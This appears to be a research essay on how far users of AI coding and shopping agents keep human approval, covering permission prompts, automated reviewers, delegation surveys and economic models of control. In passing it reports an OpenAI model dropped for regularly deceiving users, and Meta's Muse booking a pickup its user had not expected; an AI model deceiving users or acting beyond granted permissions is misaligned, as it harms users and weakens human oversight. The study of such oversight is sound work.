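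Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. If the testers in Anthropic's study were typical, many of those who say they read carefully must miss a lot.

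Salerno and colleagues also warn against treating repeated approval as a preference. Someone who clicks "allow" for the fortieth time may be tired or behind on their work, and may not want the agent to make such decisions from now on. This is a fair objection to treating the 97% as evidence that users want automation, but it applies less to the quarter of sessions that began with the prompts bypassed, because somebody had decided not to be asked at all. Fatigue may explain that decision too, but customers who find a control too tiring to use still don't create much demand for it.

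Part of the problem is the prompts themselves, and some users may have objected to how they were asked rather than to being asked at all. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A short, routine-looking command can start a script whose contents the user never sees.

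Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found that people supervise agents much better under easier conditions. The participants, who were not software workers, supervised an agent through a simulated day of everyday errands. One group of 34 approved or refused each of the agent's 18 actions, which were described in plain language. They blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond what the user had requested, more than four times the rate at which Anthropic's testers stopped dangerous commands. But they made only 18 decisions, and 7 of the actions went too far, whereas the testers had to notice one bad command among many good ones.

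Another group in the same experiment could set rules in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. For each, they could allow it, forbid it or be asked every time. They chose to be asked in 114 of 140 cases, but when the agent then asked, they approved 67% of the actions that went beyond the task. They may have welcomed some of these actions, since everyone who was asked let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight.

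Participants in all of Yan's groups reported a strong sense of control, including those for whom a model handled 8 of the 18 actions. A seller could apparently take over many routine decisions without customers feeling they had lost much control.

### The same change in rival products

OpenAI made a similar change to Codex in April 2026. By default, Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can read files, edit them and run commands without asking, and it needs the user's approval to act outside it. Users who found this tiresome could switch to Full Access, which removes the limits. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a third mode, in which a separate agent decides whether to approve actions outside the sandbox.

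In an example of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 would have interrupted the user under manual approval. The reviewing agent approved 713 of the 720. Of the 7 it refused, Codex found a safer way to continue in 4 cases and asked the user in the other 3, so the user made 3 decisions instead of 720.

According to OpenAI's documentation, Auto-review changes who handles requests that already need approval, without expanding what Codex may do. By the end of April, the mode accounted for most use of Codex's desktop version within OpenAI, measured by the amount of text its models processed. These users work for the company that makes Codex, so they are not typical customers.

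Other companies have also moved toward automatic approval. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes settings in GitHub's Copilot and in Cursor, another coding tool, that let users approve a whole session in advance or skip approval entirely. It also cites Anthropic's figure of an 84% reduction in prompts when Claude Code can act freely inside a sandbox. These companies mostly keep a manual setting for customers who want one, but much of their effort goes into asking for approval less often.

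In businesses, someone other than the user often decides how much control the user keeps. Garner Health, a customer that Anthropic names, made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees. Gusto, another customer, adopted it because its engineers were so tired of prompts that they were bypassing the checks entirely. The engineers wanted fewer interruptions and the company wanted more safety. Auto mode gave both some of what they wanted, and neither was asking for a person to approve each action.

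### What developers have kept

People use their control much more when the decision is larger. Claude can present a plan and wait for approval before it starts work, and users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of requests to carry out single actions. A plan sets out what the agent will build and how, so rejecting one can save an hour of wasted work. A plan is also easier to judge than a line of code that may do many different things.

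The two rates are not quite comparable, because people often reject a plan to get a better one, and those who ask to see a plan presumably mean to read it. Users also may not keep this form of control. Vonk stopped using Claude Code's plan mode when he moved to auto mode in June, and Aleinikov subtitled his comparison of the modes "Why Plan Mode Died". Two bloggers are too few to show a trend, but they are heavy users, whose habits others may later adopt.

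Interruptions seem to serve the same purpose as rejected plans. When Wu and colleagues asked people why they stepped in, 65% said the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 51% said it had changed more than they requested. Only 34% said it was about to run a risky command. People mostly use their control to shape what the agent makes, and they are more willing to leave the safety of individual steps to someone or something else.

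This kind of control could outlast the habit of approving actions, because even a safer agent cannot know what its user wants until the user has somehow expressed it. But much of what users need is for the agent to understand them, and better models may guess their intentions more accurately or ask better questions. The fall in interventions among Anthropic's staff suggests that this had already begun by late 2025.

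Many developers also want to set limits in advance. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56.1% said they would never let it act with full administrator rights. Half set limits before the agent starts. One developer told Wu and colleagues that they wanted to decide exactly what an agent could touch "without having to supervise every action". Such a limit takes the user a few minutes to set once, and it still applies when they are tired.

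A minority still wants to be asked each time. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 22.4% refused to give blanket permission. The sample was small and recruited partly through the researchers' own contacts, so the true share could be quite different. A company can serve these customers cheaply because Manual mode already exists and needs no extra staff, so the mode's continued availability is weak evidence that many people use it.

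Developers have a last chance to take control when they review the finished code, before it becomes part of the product. About half of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues carefully reviewed most or all of what their agents wrote. But 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the amount of code, and half admitted that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. In December 2025, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI similarly argued in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that AI was producing more code than people could thoroughly check and that automated review had to help.

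Osmani, Lunt and Wang (2026) write in *How the Claude Code team does code review* that Claude produces about 90% of Claude Code's own code and checks most changes before any person sees them. A classifier then sets the number of human approvals each change needs (two, one or none) based on its risk, although some parts of the code always need a person's approval. The team wants most changes to involve at most one person, who may be the one who gave the agent the task.

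The team's results give it little reason to go back. Between June and September 2026, the number of changes it accepted more than doubled, while the share it later had to undo fell by more than 40%. The team treats human attention as scarce and tries to use as little of it as it can without causing more failures. An outside customer with weaker tests, or with no quick way to undo a mistake, would have more reason to keep a person reading the changes. That would also give the customer someone to hold responsible, though the reviewer may not welcome the role. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 46% of developers worried about having to answer for code that they did not fully understand or that no longer felt like theirs.

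## Personal AI agents: what people would delegate and what they would pay to keep

A personal AI agent does everyday jobs such as sorting email, booking travel and shopping, often while its user is busy with something else. Its users face much the same choice as programmers with coding agents, but about their own money, messages and appointments. In September 2026, Meta released an agent called Muse and OpenAI released one called Dots. Both companies ask users to approve purchases, and surveys suggest that many people want this kind of say. But there seem to be no published figures on what users would pay to keep it, or how many would give it up if they could.

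### Which tasks people would hand over

The broadest evidence on what people would delegate comes from Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*. Between April and July 2026, they asked 289 US adults about 45 tasks in nine areas of life. Each person judged one randomly drawn task from each area, for a total of 2,601 judgments. Participants rated how much of each task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it, from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire task), and said what they would pay for an automated version.

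| Area of life | How much to hand over (average, 0 to 4) | Median one-off payment | Median monthly payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | $5 | $3 |
| Communication | 2.37 | $6.50 | $5 |
| Learning | 2.26 | $10 | $5 |
| Household | 2.09 | $10 | $5 |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | $10 | $5 |
| Work | 1.96 | $15 | $8.99 |
| Physical health | 1.95 | $10 | $5 |
| Creative work | 1.93 | $10 | $5 |
| Mental health | 1.51 | $5 | $2 |

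In most judgments, people would have handed over only part of the task. They would have handed over all of it in 15.0% of judgments and none of it in 16.0%. The averages hide divisions in some areas. In personal finance, 17.0% of answers were for handing over everything and 18.7% for handing over nothing, so a company selling a financial agent would meet both kinds of customer.

The participants were probably more willing to delegate than most Americans. All of them had used AI before, 62% viewed it positively, and 29% were under 25. Tasks averaged fewer than 60 judgments each, so the figures for whole areas are more reliable than those for single tasks.

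Wheeler and colleagues then estimated how each factor they had measured was related to the wish to delegate, holding the others constant. Trust in the agent had the strongest relationship, with each extra point of trust on a five-point scale associated with a 0.47-point stronger wish to delegate. The wish was 0.16 points stronger among people who had already used AI for the task, and 0.07 points stronger for each extra point of expected savings. It was 0.08 points weaker for each extra point of worry that automation would make life less exciting or fulfilling. Privacy concerns had no detectable relationship with the wish to delegate.

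The worry about fulfilment is the most likely of these to remain as AI improves, because an agent that plans a perfect holiday still takes the planning away from someone who enjoys it. But the effect is small. Someone with the greatest possible worry would want to delegate about 0.3 points less than someone with no worry, while someone with complete trust would want to delegate about 1.9 points more than someone with no trust. If better agents earn more trust, most people will probably want to delegate more, including many who would miss doing the task. This assumes that trust makes people want to delegate, but people who are keen to be rid of a task may also persuade themselves that the agent can be trusted.

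### What they would pay for

The median answer was $10 for one-off use and $5 for a monthly subscription, and about three in ten answers were zero. Each price covers a single task, so an agent that handled dozens could be worth much more.

How much people want to delegate a task is a poor predictor of how much they would pay for help with it. People most wanted to delegate travel, yet they offered less for it than for nearly anything else, perhaps because they book trips rarely and booking sites are free. They offered the most for help at work, where they wanted to delegate less than average. Wheeler and colleagues found that people who wanted more automation of a task were more likely to pay something for it, but among those willing to pay, they did not offer significantly more. People who expected bigger savings offered more.

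All of these are prices for automation. Measuring the value of control would have required two prices, one for an agent that acts alone and one for an agent that asks first. The result slightly favours sellers of automation, since people who wanted the AI to do more were also more likely to say they would pay. The payments were also hypothetical.

### Letting the agent act, but keeping the last word

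People who wanted any AI help with a task also described in their own words how the AI should do it. Wheeler and colleagues sorted 2,156 answers, many of which fitted more than one category. In 66.2%, people asked the AI to help them or work alongside them, and in 48.0% they asked it to do the job itself. About a quarter asked for both. One person wanted an agent to arrange appointments but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment".

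Wheeler and colleagues call this arrangement bounded autonomy and say participants often favoured it. Their own count gives it only modest support, since people explicitly kept the right to review, approve, choose or override in 8.8% of answers. For scheduling appointments, 76.8% of answers asked the AI to carry out the task.

The other 91% would not necessarily have let an agent act without their approval. The question was about how the AI should do the task, and many people may have assumed that they would make the decisions. Someone who asks an AI to "help me" probably expects to stay in charge. People also seem much keener on approving an agent's actions when they are offered the option, as in Yan's experiment, where participants who could choose to be asked usually did. A company that offers an "ask me every time" setting can expect many customers to choose it, but few may complain if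 it is missing.

Workers give similar answers. Wheeler and colleagues cite Shao and others, who studied 844 tasks in 104 US occupations and found that workers most often preferred an equal partnership with AI agents. For nearly half of the tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than experts thought technically necessary. However, their employers will usually choose the software.

Wider surveys also find a wish for control. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, half of US adults were more concerned than excited about AI in everyday life, and most wanted more say in how it affects them. It is hard to tell what these people would buy, because some may want to approve what their own agent does, while others may be thinking of an employer who screens their job application with AI or an insurer who sets their premium with it. No setting in a personal agent would give them control over those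 decisions. Survey respondents also don't have to pay for the control they say they want, and the same is true of drivers who tell pollsters they want manual controls in a self-driving car.

### How much money people give up to keep a decision

Economists have used real money to measure people's wish for control. In an experiment by Owens and colleagues, participants chose between two bets on a quiz. One paid if they answered a particular question correctly, and the other paid if their partner answered a different question correctly. Participants also estimated how likely each bet was to pay.

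These estimates make it possible to separate a wish for control from overconfidence. If people cared only about money, they would have picked whichever bet they thought more likely to pay, and so bet on themselves in 56.4% of decisions. They actually did so in 64.9%. The extra 8.5 points are choices in which people kept control even though, by their own estimates, it would cost them money.

To see how this becomes a premium, take a participant who can win $10 with either bet. She thinks that she has a 60% chance of answering her question and that her partner has a 66% chance of answering his:

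- betting on herself is worth 0.60 × $10 = $6.00
- betting on her partner is worth 0.66 × $10 = $6.60

If she bets on herself, she gives up $0.60, or about 9% of the $6.60 she could have expected. Owens and colleagues estimate that the average participant would give up at most 8% to 15% of their expected earnings to bet on themselves. If the partner had a 66% chance of success, a participant with that limit would still bet on themselves as long as they thought their own chance was above a cutoff somewhere between 56% and 61%.

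Now suppose she has overrated herself and her true chance is 50%. Her bet is really worth $5.00, so she loses $1.60, or 24%, by keeping control. Only $0.60 of that counts towards the control premium, because she doesn't know she is losing the other dollar. In a 2012 working paper on the experiment, Owens and colleagues compared participants with people who had accurate beliefs and cared only about money. They found that 34% of the difference could be explained only by a control premium, and that overconfidence explained some of the rest. Better information can correct overconfidence, so an AI agent that shows customers how much it has saved them could win over those who think they are better shoppers than it is, but not those who knowingly pay to choose for themselves.

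Bartling, Fehr and Herz used a different method, in which participants could make a decision or delegate it to someone else. Each participant stated the minimum effort the other person would have to put in for delegating to be worthwhile. At that level, the participant should have been indifferent between keeping the decision and delegating it. The researchers then turned the two options into lotteries with the same prizes and chances but no decision to make, and asked what each was worth. The large majority valued the delegation lottery more highly, which means they had been giving up something of value just to keep the decision.

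Neither experiment involved a machine or a product for sale. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* links them to the adjustable algorithms of Dietvorst and colleagues because people in all these studies may have wanted to be the author of the result. If that is right, it could be hard to charge for control, because people may need very little of it. In the forecasting experiments, people were about as satisfied with a change of two percentiles as with a larger one, and a shopper may be just as satisfied with tapping "approve" on a purchase that an agent has chosen.

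Approving a purchase usually takes a few seconds, so most people could keep that step even if they wanted it only slightly. But a user who misses the request can lose money. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a Dot that notices a $300 price cut on a television its user recently bought, and starts a refund request once the user approves. If the user missed one such message in ten, the approval step would cost an average of $30 per refund, or 10% of the saving. That is within the range that Owens and colleagues found people would give up to keep control of a decision. If the user missed three in ten, the step would cost 30% of the saving, and the average person in that experiment would have given up control at a much smaller loss.

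### What users of Dots and Muse can decide

OpenAI launched Dots on 29 September 2026. A Dot has its own computer and works through the apps its user connects. According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), users define what their Dots may do alone and can add Custom Rules, and a separate check runs before a Dot acts. ChatGPT's settings for connected apps include "Always allow", which saves an approval for later. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists exceptions, including actions that need an additional safety review.

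OpenAI is stricter about money. In November it introduced ChatGPT Wallet, which lets Dots pay for things. The user adds a card once. For each purchase, the user reviews the items and the total, picks a card and approves the payment with a security check such as a fingerprint (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*).

Meta has a similar rule for Muse. GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) reports that users can close the app while Muse compares products, but must approve each purchase separately, even if they have connected the shop and saved a payment method.

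The companies require these approvals, so the approvals don't show that customers demanded them. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a system built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa that preserves card protections for eligible disputes. A recorded approval is useful in such a dispute, so banks and card companies may want one whether or not shoppers do.

OpenAI doesn't plan to keep asking customers about every purchase. Steele reports that it told customers it expects them "to be able to delegate purchases entirely to their agent" by setting limits in advance on spending, types of purchase or periods of time. Walmart has already introduced a scheme, announced in time for Black Friday, in which Muse has its own profile at the shop and the customer sets how much it may spend, according to KBY Technologies' *Walmart Meta Muse AI Shopping*.

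A spending limit resembles the boundaries that many programmers set for coding agents. It limits the cost of a mistake but doesn't control what the agent buys. An agent with a $200 limit could still buy a $180 coat that its user would never have chosen.

Standing permissions can also cover more than users realise. Matt Robb, a seller in Toronto, had allowed Muse to answer messages on Facebook Marketplace. According to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026), Muse arranged for a buyer to collect a keyboard from his building while he was away. The buyer waited for about 20 minutes and left without it. Robb had expected Muse to ask him again before anyone visited, and evidently hadn't realised that it could make an appointment in a reply.

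A user who approves only the final step leaves the earlier decisions to the agent. *Meta's shopping agent must fill its top 5 picks with well-known merchants* (Rijo, 2026) describes a reported instruction file that has the agent, Muse, check at most three web stores per request. A user who approves every purchase can turn down a bad offer but won't see a better one from a store Muse didn't check. Meta also plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale. Users may change their minds when asked for approval, so the fee gives Meta a reason to make approval quick or, eventually, unnecessary.

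Anthropic lets users of its browser agent approve actions manually, use an automatic mode with safety checks, or skip all approvals, although some websites still require approval for every action. The *Claude for Chrome permissions guide* says that the automatic mode uses up more of a customer's allowance than the other options. Customers who choose it therefore give up a little more of their allowance to be asked less often, which is the reverse of paying a premium for control. The share of customers who accept that trade would be good evidence of how much they value control, but the guide doesn't give it.

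### How many people use them

Muse spread quickly. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said on 21 October that more than 10 million people had used it (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). He said demand was so high that he had to get the payment company Stripe to raise credit limits. He was speaking to investors and had good reason to sound positive, but his account suggests that having to approve each purchase did not stop people from shopping with Muse.

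No comparable count for Dots seems to be public. At first, Dots on personal accounts required ChatGPT Pro, which starts at $100 a month (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*). On 2 December OpenAI added Dots to the cheaper Plus plan and let US customers on that plan begin using Wallet. ChatGPT had nearly 100 million paying users by the end of September, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026), so many people could now have a Dot. Dots are also on by default for ChatGPT Enterprise customers, so any future total that included them would partly reflect their employers' choices.

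Businesses also limit the use of agents. Steele reports that Amazon moved to block Muse almost immediately and that United Airlines restricted agents' access to its website and apps. Customers may therefore give up on an agent simply because it couldn't access a company's website or app.

Even complete uptake figures would be weak evidence of how much customers want control, because nobody can yet choose between a Dot that asks before each purchase and one that doesn't. If OpenAI introduces advance approval as planned, it will have a better test. Customers could then keep confirming each purchase or set a budget and stop confirming, and OpenAI could count how many chose each. The default will affect their choices, as it did for Claude Code.

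### Whether publicised misbehaviour changed anything

During 2026 OpenAI disclosed many cases in which its AI systems had misbehaved, including by deceiving users and breaching computer security. Going by the 2015 experiments, one might expect people to respond by avoiding Dots, or at least supervising them more closely.

The company responded to the worry the day before the launch, announcing that it had abandoned a newer model, partly because that model regularly deceived users. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), a summary of reporting by the newsletter Platformer, describes how executives made an effort to assure users that Dots would run on an earlier, better-behaved model. But Dots had approvals and rules from the start, so there is no earlier version for comparison, and OpenAI might have included these safeguards even without the worry. In November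 the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compared OpenAI's revised Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, with the previous version. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), he judged the two similar in philosophy and in practice.

There is even less evidence about users. Steele thinks that stories about unreliable AI and security breaches could make customers reluctant to use Wallet, which is reasonable but only a prediction. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) describes the launch as generally well received. OpenAI widened access within about nine weeks, which it would have been unlikely to do if customers were leaving in large numbers. But Ortiz also reports that OpenAI had limited the launch partly because Dots need so much computing power, and that it credited the expansion to greater efficiency. The wider release may therefore reflect lower costs more than strong demand.

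There seem to be no published data on whether people who heard about the incidents used agents less, refused more requests or tightened their rules. Reading about a mistake by somebody else's agent is also a weaker experience than watching your own make one, and robotaxi passengers mostly kept riding after accidents they had only heard about. A better test would be whether people changed their own Dot's permissions in the weeks after it made a mistake. OpenAI could probably check this with its existing records.

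## When a wish for control survives competition: a worked calculation

Nobody has published how much users of Dots or Muse would pay to keep control over the final decision, but the 2018 forecasting experiments allow a rough calculation of when a firm gains by offering that control. It compares the accuracy gained when control leads more people to use the algorithm with the accuracy lost when they edit its answers.

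### When control improves results

The calculation needs five quantities:

- H, the average error people make on their own
- M, the average error of the unaltered algorithm
- e, the error that users' edits add to the algorithm's (negative if the edits help)
- a<sub>0</sub>, the share of people who use the algorithm when they cannot adjust it
- a<sub>1</sub>, the share who use it when they can

Everyone else relies on their own judgment. The average error of the whole group is then:

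fixed version: H − a<sub>0</sub> × (H − M)

adjustable version: H − a<sub>1</sub> × (H − M) + a<sub>1</sub> × e

The adjustable version therefore gives the smaller error when:

(a<sub>1</sub> − a<sub>0</sub>) × (H − M) > a<sub>1</sub> × e

The left side is the gain from people who use the algorithm only because they can adjust it. The right side is the harm from edits, counted across all users because those who would have accepted the fixed version can now edit the forecasts too.

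The experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues provide a value for each quantity. In Study 2, 47% of people used the model when it was fixed and 70% when it was adjustable. In the second round of Study 3, people were off by 24.5 percentiles on their own and by 18.2 when they used only the model. Free edits raised the model's error by 2.05 percentiles, while people who made limited edits were off by 0.3 less than the model. The table shows the calculation with these figures, then repeats it with invented shares for a less averse public, in which 80% would use the fixed version and 90% the adjustable one.

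| Share using the algorithm, fixed and adjustable | Edits | Gain from extra users | Harm from edits | Average error, fixed | Average error, adjustable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47% and 70% | Free | 1.45 | 1.44 | 21.54 | 21.53 |
| 47% and 70% | Limited | 1.45 | −0.21 | 21.54 | 19.88 |
| 80% and 90% | Free | 0.63 | 1.85 | 19.46 | 20.68 |
| 80% and 90% | Limited | 0.63 | −0.27 | 19.46 | 18.56 |

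With the shares from the experiment, free edits barely improve the group's forecasts, while limited edits clearly improve them. With the less averse public, free edits make the forecasts worse.

These results are rough because the figures combine two studies. Study 2 offered only limited edits, so the 70% is a guess at how many people would accept a freely adjustable model. The error figures come from groups that chose their own methods. A small change in any of the numbers could break the near tie for free edits in either direction. The case for limited edits is stronger, because the extra users would cut the average error by 1.45 percentiles even if the edits did nothing to improve the model.

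The German share price experiment by Gubaydullina and colleagues provides all five figures, though its groups also chose their own methods. Allowing adjustments of up to €5 raised use of the algorithm from 44% to 69%. The gain from the extra users is €1.22, and the harm from edits is €0.08.

### Why the seller's reason shrinks

An employer who uses an algorithm cares about its accuracy, but a company that sells one may care more about how many people buy it. Suppose the seller earns m from each user of the fixed version, and control costs it k per user in support, computing and refunds. Offering control pays when a<sub>1</sub> × (m − k) > a<sub>0</sub> × m, which rearranges to:

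k ÷ m < (a<sub>1</sub> − a<sub>0</sub>) ÷ a<sub>1</sub>

At 47% and 70%, the seller could spend up to a third of its earnings per user on control. At 80% and 90%, the limit falls to 11%, and at 95% and 97% it is about 2%.

On the adoption route, the limit depends on how many customers would refuse the product without control. That number shrinks as aversion fades, so the limit falls even if customers like control as much as ever. A customer who would prefer an override but will buy without one gives the seller no reason to provide it, unless the customer will pay extra or a rival offers one.

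A more accurate algorithm can strengthen or weaken the case for allowing edits. Suppose the model's error fell from 18.2 percentiles to 12.2 and nothing else changed. Each person persuaded to use the model would improve their forecasts by 12.3 percentiles instead of 6.3. If the same shares of people chose the model as in the experiment, the gain from extra users would nearly double to 2.83, and even unrestricted edits would be well worth allowing.

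But people who noticed the improvement would probably accept the fixed version more readily, and if the shares were 80% and 90%, the gain would be only 1.23, less than the 1.85 lost to free edits. The edits would probably also do more damage, since a nearly correct forecast is easier to make worse. If they added more than about 4 percentiles of error, free editing would do worse than the fixed version even at the original shares. Control therefore benefits a firm most while its algorithm is much better than people and they haven't noticed. Kotzian and colleagues found that people overlook an algorithm's lead, which suggests this period could last a while, though it should eventually end.

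### What the buyer gives up

On the premium route, the customer has to want control enough to bear its cost. A buyer should keep it when:

v > p + w × t + l

Here v is what having the decision is worth to them, p is any extra price, t is the time the decision takes and w is the value of that time. The last term, l, is the money they lose because the result is less accurate. It is negative if their decisions improve the result.

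A programmer who answers 100 permission prompts a day, at an assumed ten seconds each, spends 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, on them. At $60 an hour, that time costs $16.67 a day, or about $333 over a month of 20 working days.

This is 3.5% of an eight-hour day, well below the control premium of 8% to 15% that Owens and colleagues estimated. If the only loss were the time spent clicking, someone with that premium would accept 230 to 430 prompts a day. But the agent also sits idle until the user answers, and the user has to interrupt other work. If even half of the 25% difference in code changes that Anthropic reported for auto mode came from the prompts, the total loss would be several times the loss from clicking.

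The time might still be well spent if it prevented disasters. Suppose one prompt in 100 is dangerous, which is probably far too many. Anthropic's testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands, so a user like them would stop one for every 735 prompts, or about two hours of clicking at ten seconds per prompt. When an automated check was already running, the testers caught only 6 more of 1,053 dangerous commands, so each extra catch would take 17,550 prompts and about 49 hours. Unless the average dangerous command would set the user back more than a week's work, such a user needs some other reason to keep approving commands. A careful programmer who knows the project would do better, but would also need more than ten seconds per prompt.

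Control benefits customers more when the seller's interests differ from theirs. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) simulates shopping agents that can be swayed by where a product appears in a list, a weakness that the platform and its sellers learn to exploit. The harm to buyers fell by 9% when they ignored the agent and picked the best product themselves in 10% of purchases, by 20% when they did so in 20% of purchases, and by 59% when they did so in half. An override in this model protects mainly the purchase it applies to, so a buyer who wants full protection has to do nearly all the shopping. Real buyers would gain less, because they cannot always tell which product is best.

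### Whether people's edits help or harm

The calculation depends heavily on e, and the forecasting experiments measured it on only a few tasks. Much more research compares people working with AI to people alone and AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as with a freely adjustable algorithm.

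People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23. The result depended mostly on which one that was. When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse by 0.54, so e was positive. When people were better, the combination did better than people alone by 0.46.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one experiment. The AI alone was right 73% of the time on both. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so involving them added 4 percentage points to the AI's error rate. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, so involving them cut the AI's error rate by 17 points. The researchers suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves.

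Even the hotel reviewers could have been worth including if they had needed control to persuade them to use the algorithm. At the 2018 shares, 47% using it without control and 70% with control, the extra users would have reduced errors by 4.1 points and the edits would have added 2.8. If those shares had been 80% and 90%, the extra users would have reduced errors by 1.8 points and the edits would have added 3.6.

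Most of those experiments used AI from before the current generation. The researchers now use AI agents to search for new studies and update the results. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, report 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, hardly any of which were in the earlier analysis. As before, people with AI beat people alone, by 0.53, but fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35.

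The second figure rests on only 171 results, because more than nine in ten of all the results lacked a test of the AI alone. A firm can learn from the rest that AI helps its staff, but not whether the AI would have done better without them. The AI agents may also have made mistakes, and the researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each step. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so it probably includes few results on the newest models.

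In the 2024 analysis, human-AI combinations did slightly better than either alone on creative work, though the gain could have been due to chance. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, had people design computer games with an AI coding agent and sold the games to other participants. Across three studies with 1,025 people, however, games that an AI designed on its own did better than those of amateurs and of professional creatives, which the human designers did not expect. If users overrate their own contribution in this way, they will keep making edits that lower the quality of the product.

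In some settings e is clearly negative. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses for over 2,100 realistic cases. Groups that combined doctors and AI were more accurate than either alone, because the two made different kinds of error. This shows that human judgment can still improve accuracy, but it is weaker support for letting a doctor override the AI. Pooling opinions gives no single doctor the final say, and a doctor who could overrule the group might undo the gain.

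A person can also help by knowing something the algorithm does not, as the merchants at the spare parts chain did. Dividing up the work seems to help too. In their 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results in studies where people and AI handled different parts of a task, although those studies may have differed in other ways. A firm could divide the work like this and keep people involved while giving them no power over the AI's part.

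### The case that competition pushes people out

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, the longer version of their *Position* paper, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect competition to favour AI decisions over human ones across the economy. They argue that AI will come to make better and faster decisions about investment, supplies and much else, so a firm that insists on strict human oversight will fall behind rivals that do not. AI can also work without rest, and a firm can copy it for the price of the computing power, while a human expert takes years to train and employing one involves payroll taxes and labour law.

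Once people expect AI to take over a task, they have less reason to learn it and firms have less reason to teach it. Fewer people can then do the task well, which strengthens the case for using AI. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a similar cycle and finds that keeping a human in the loop is unstable. Automation removes the junior work through which people become experts, and experts who check an AI's output produce the data that trains it to work without them. Both accounts predict that e in the inequality will rise, because the people doing the editing will know less.

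Customers could in principle pay for human control, but Kulveit and colleagues doubt that they will keep enough money to do so. Most people's spending power comes from their work. If AI does the work, wages fall and consumers have less influence over what businesses offer. Even if redistribution keeps people comfortable, their share of all spending could shrink as AI systems make more of the purchases. Then even if every human customer insisted on control, they might influence only a small part of the economy.

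Firms may not stop this even if they foresee it. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models firms that all know automation cuts workers' income and therefore spending. They still automate more than is best for them as a group, because the lost sales fall partly on other firms.

Kulveit and colleagues think rules that require human oversight would help, but mostly as stopgaps. The more such rules cost, the stronger the incentive to get around them, and countries that adopt them may fall behind those that don't.

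This argument rests on incentives, not measurements, and it assumes that AI will outdo people at nearly everything. That was a bolder assumption in January 2025 than it is now. Some evidence also suggests that firms already plan to reduce oversight as their confidence grows. In interviews reported in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), nearly all the practitioners wanted a human in the loop for now, but many expected people to supervise more loosely later. One, from the energy industry, spoke of learning to "incrementally release the human". The exception was a defence project in which national law requires a human to be responsible for lethal decisions.

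### Whether a committed minority can sustain a niche

The usual reply is that competition gives customers what they want, and some of them want a person in charge. Those customers don't consider a cheaper product better if it decides for them. A version with control can survive even if they are a minority. If n customers each bring in an extra m a year for that version, and keeping it on sale costs F a year, it survives as long as n × m > F.

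Some marketing researchers expect niches of this kind. In research by Stefano Puntoni and others, reported by Knowledge at Wharton, consumers valued human labour in certain products. The article suggests that firms may want to keep employees for that reason. A marketing professor quoted in a press summary on the technology site Slashdot predicts that some companies will stand out by refusing to use AI, and that people will pay more for things made by humans.

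When Conlon and Schwardmann tested this with purchases, telling buyers that a person had designed a game did not make them willing to pay more for it. Buyers of games may care less about human involvement than buyers of paintings or therapy do. A taste for human-made goods is also different from a wish to make decisions oneself, so a product that leaves a decision with its buyer is a better test of the wish for control.

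### What happened to the manual gearbox

A manual gearbox is such a product. The driver chooses the gear, while an automatic chooses it for them. Both kinds have been on sale for decades, and buyers spend real money knowing what they are giving up.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2026) puts the share of new vehicles with manual transmissions at 34.6% in 1980, 9.7% in 2000, 3.8% in 2010 and 0.9% in 2024, with a preliminary figure of 0.6% for 2025. Europe moved away from manuals later but faster, according to *Numbers Don't Lie* (Munoz, 2025).

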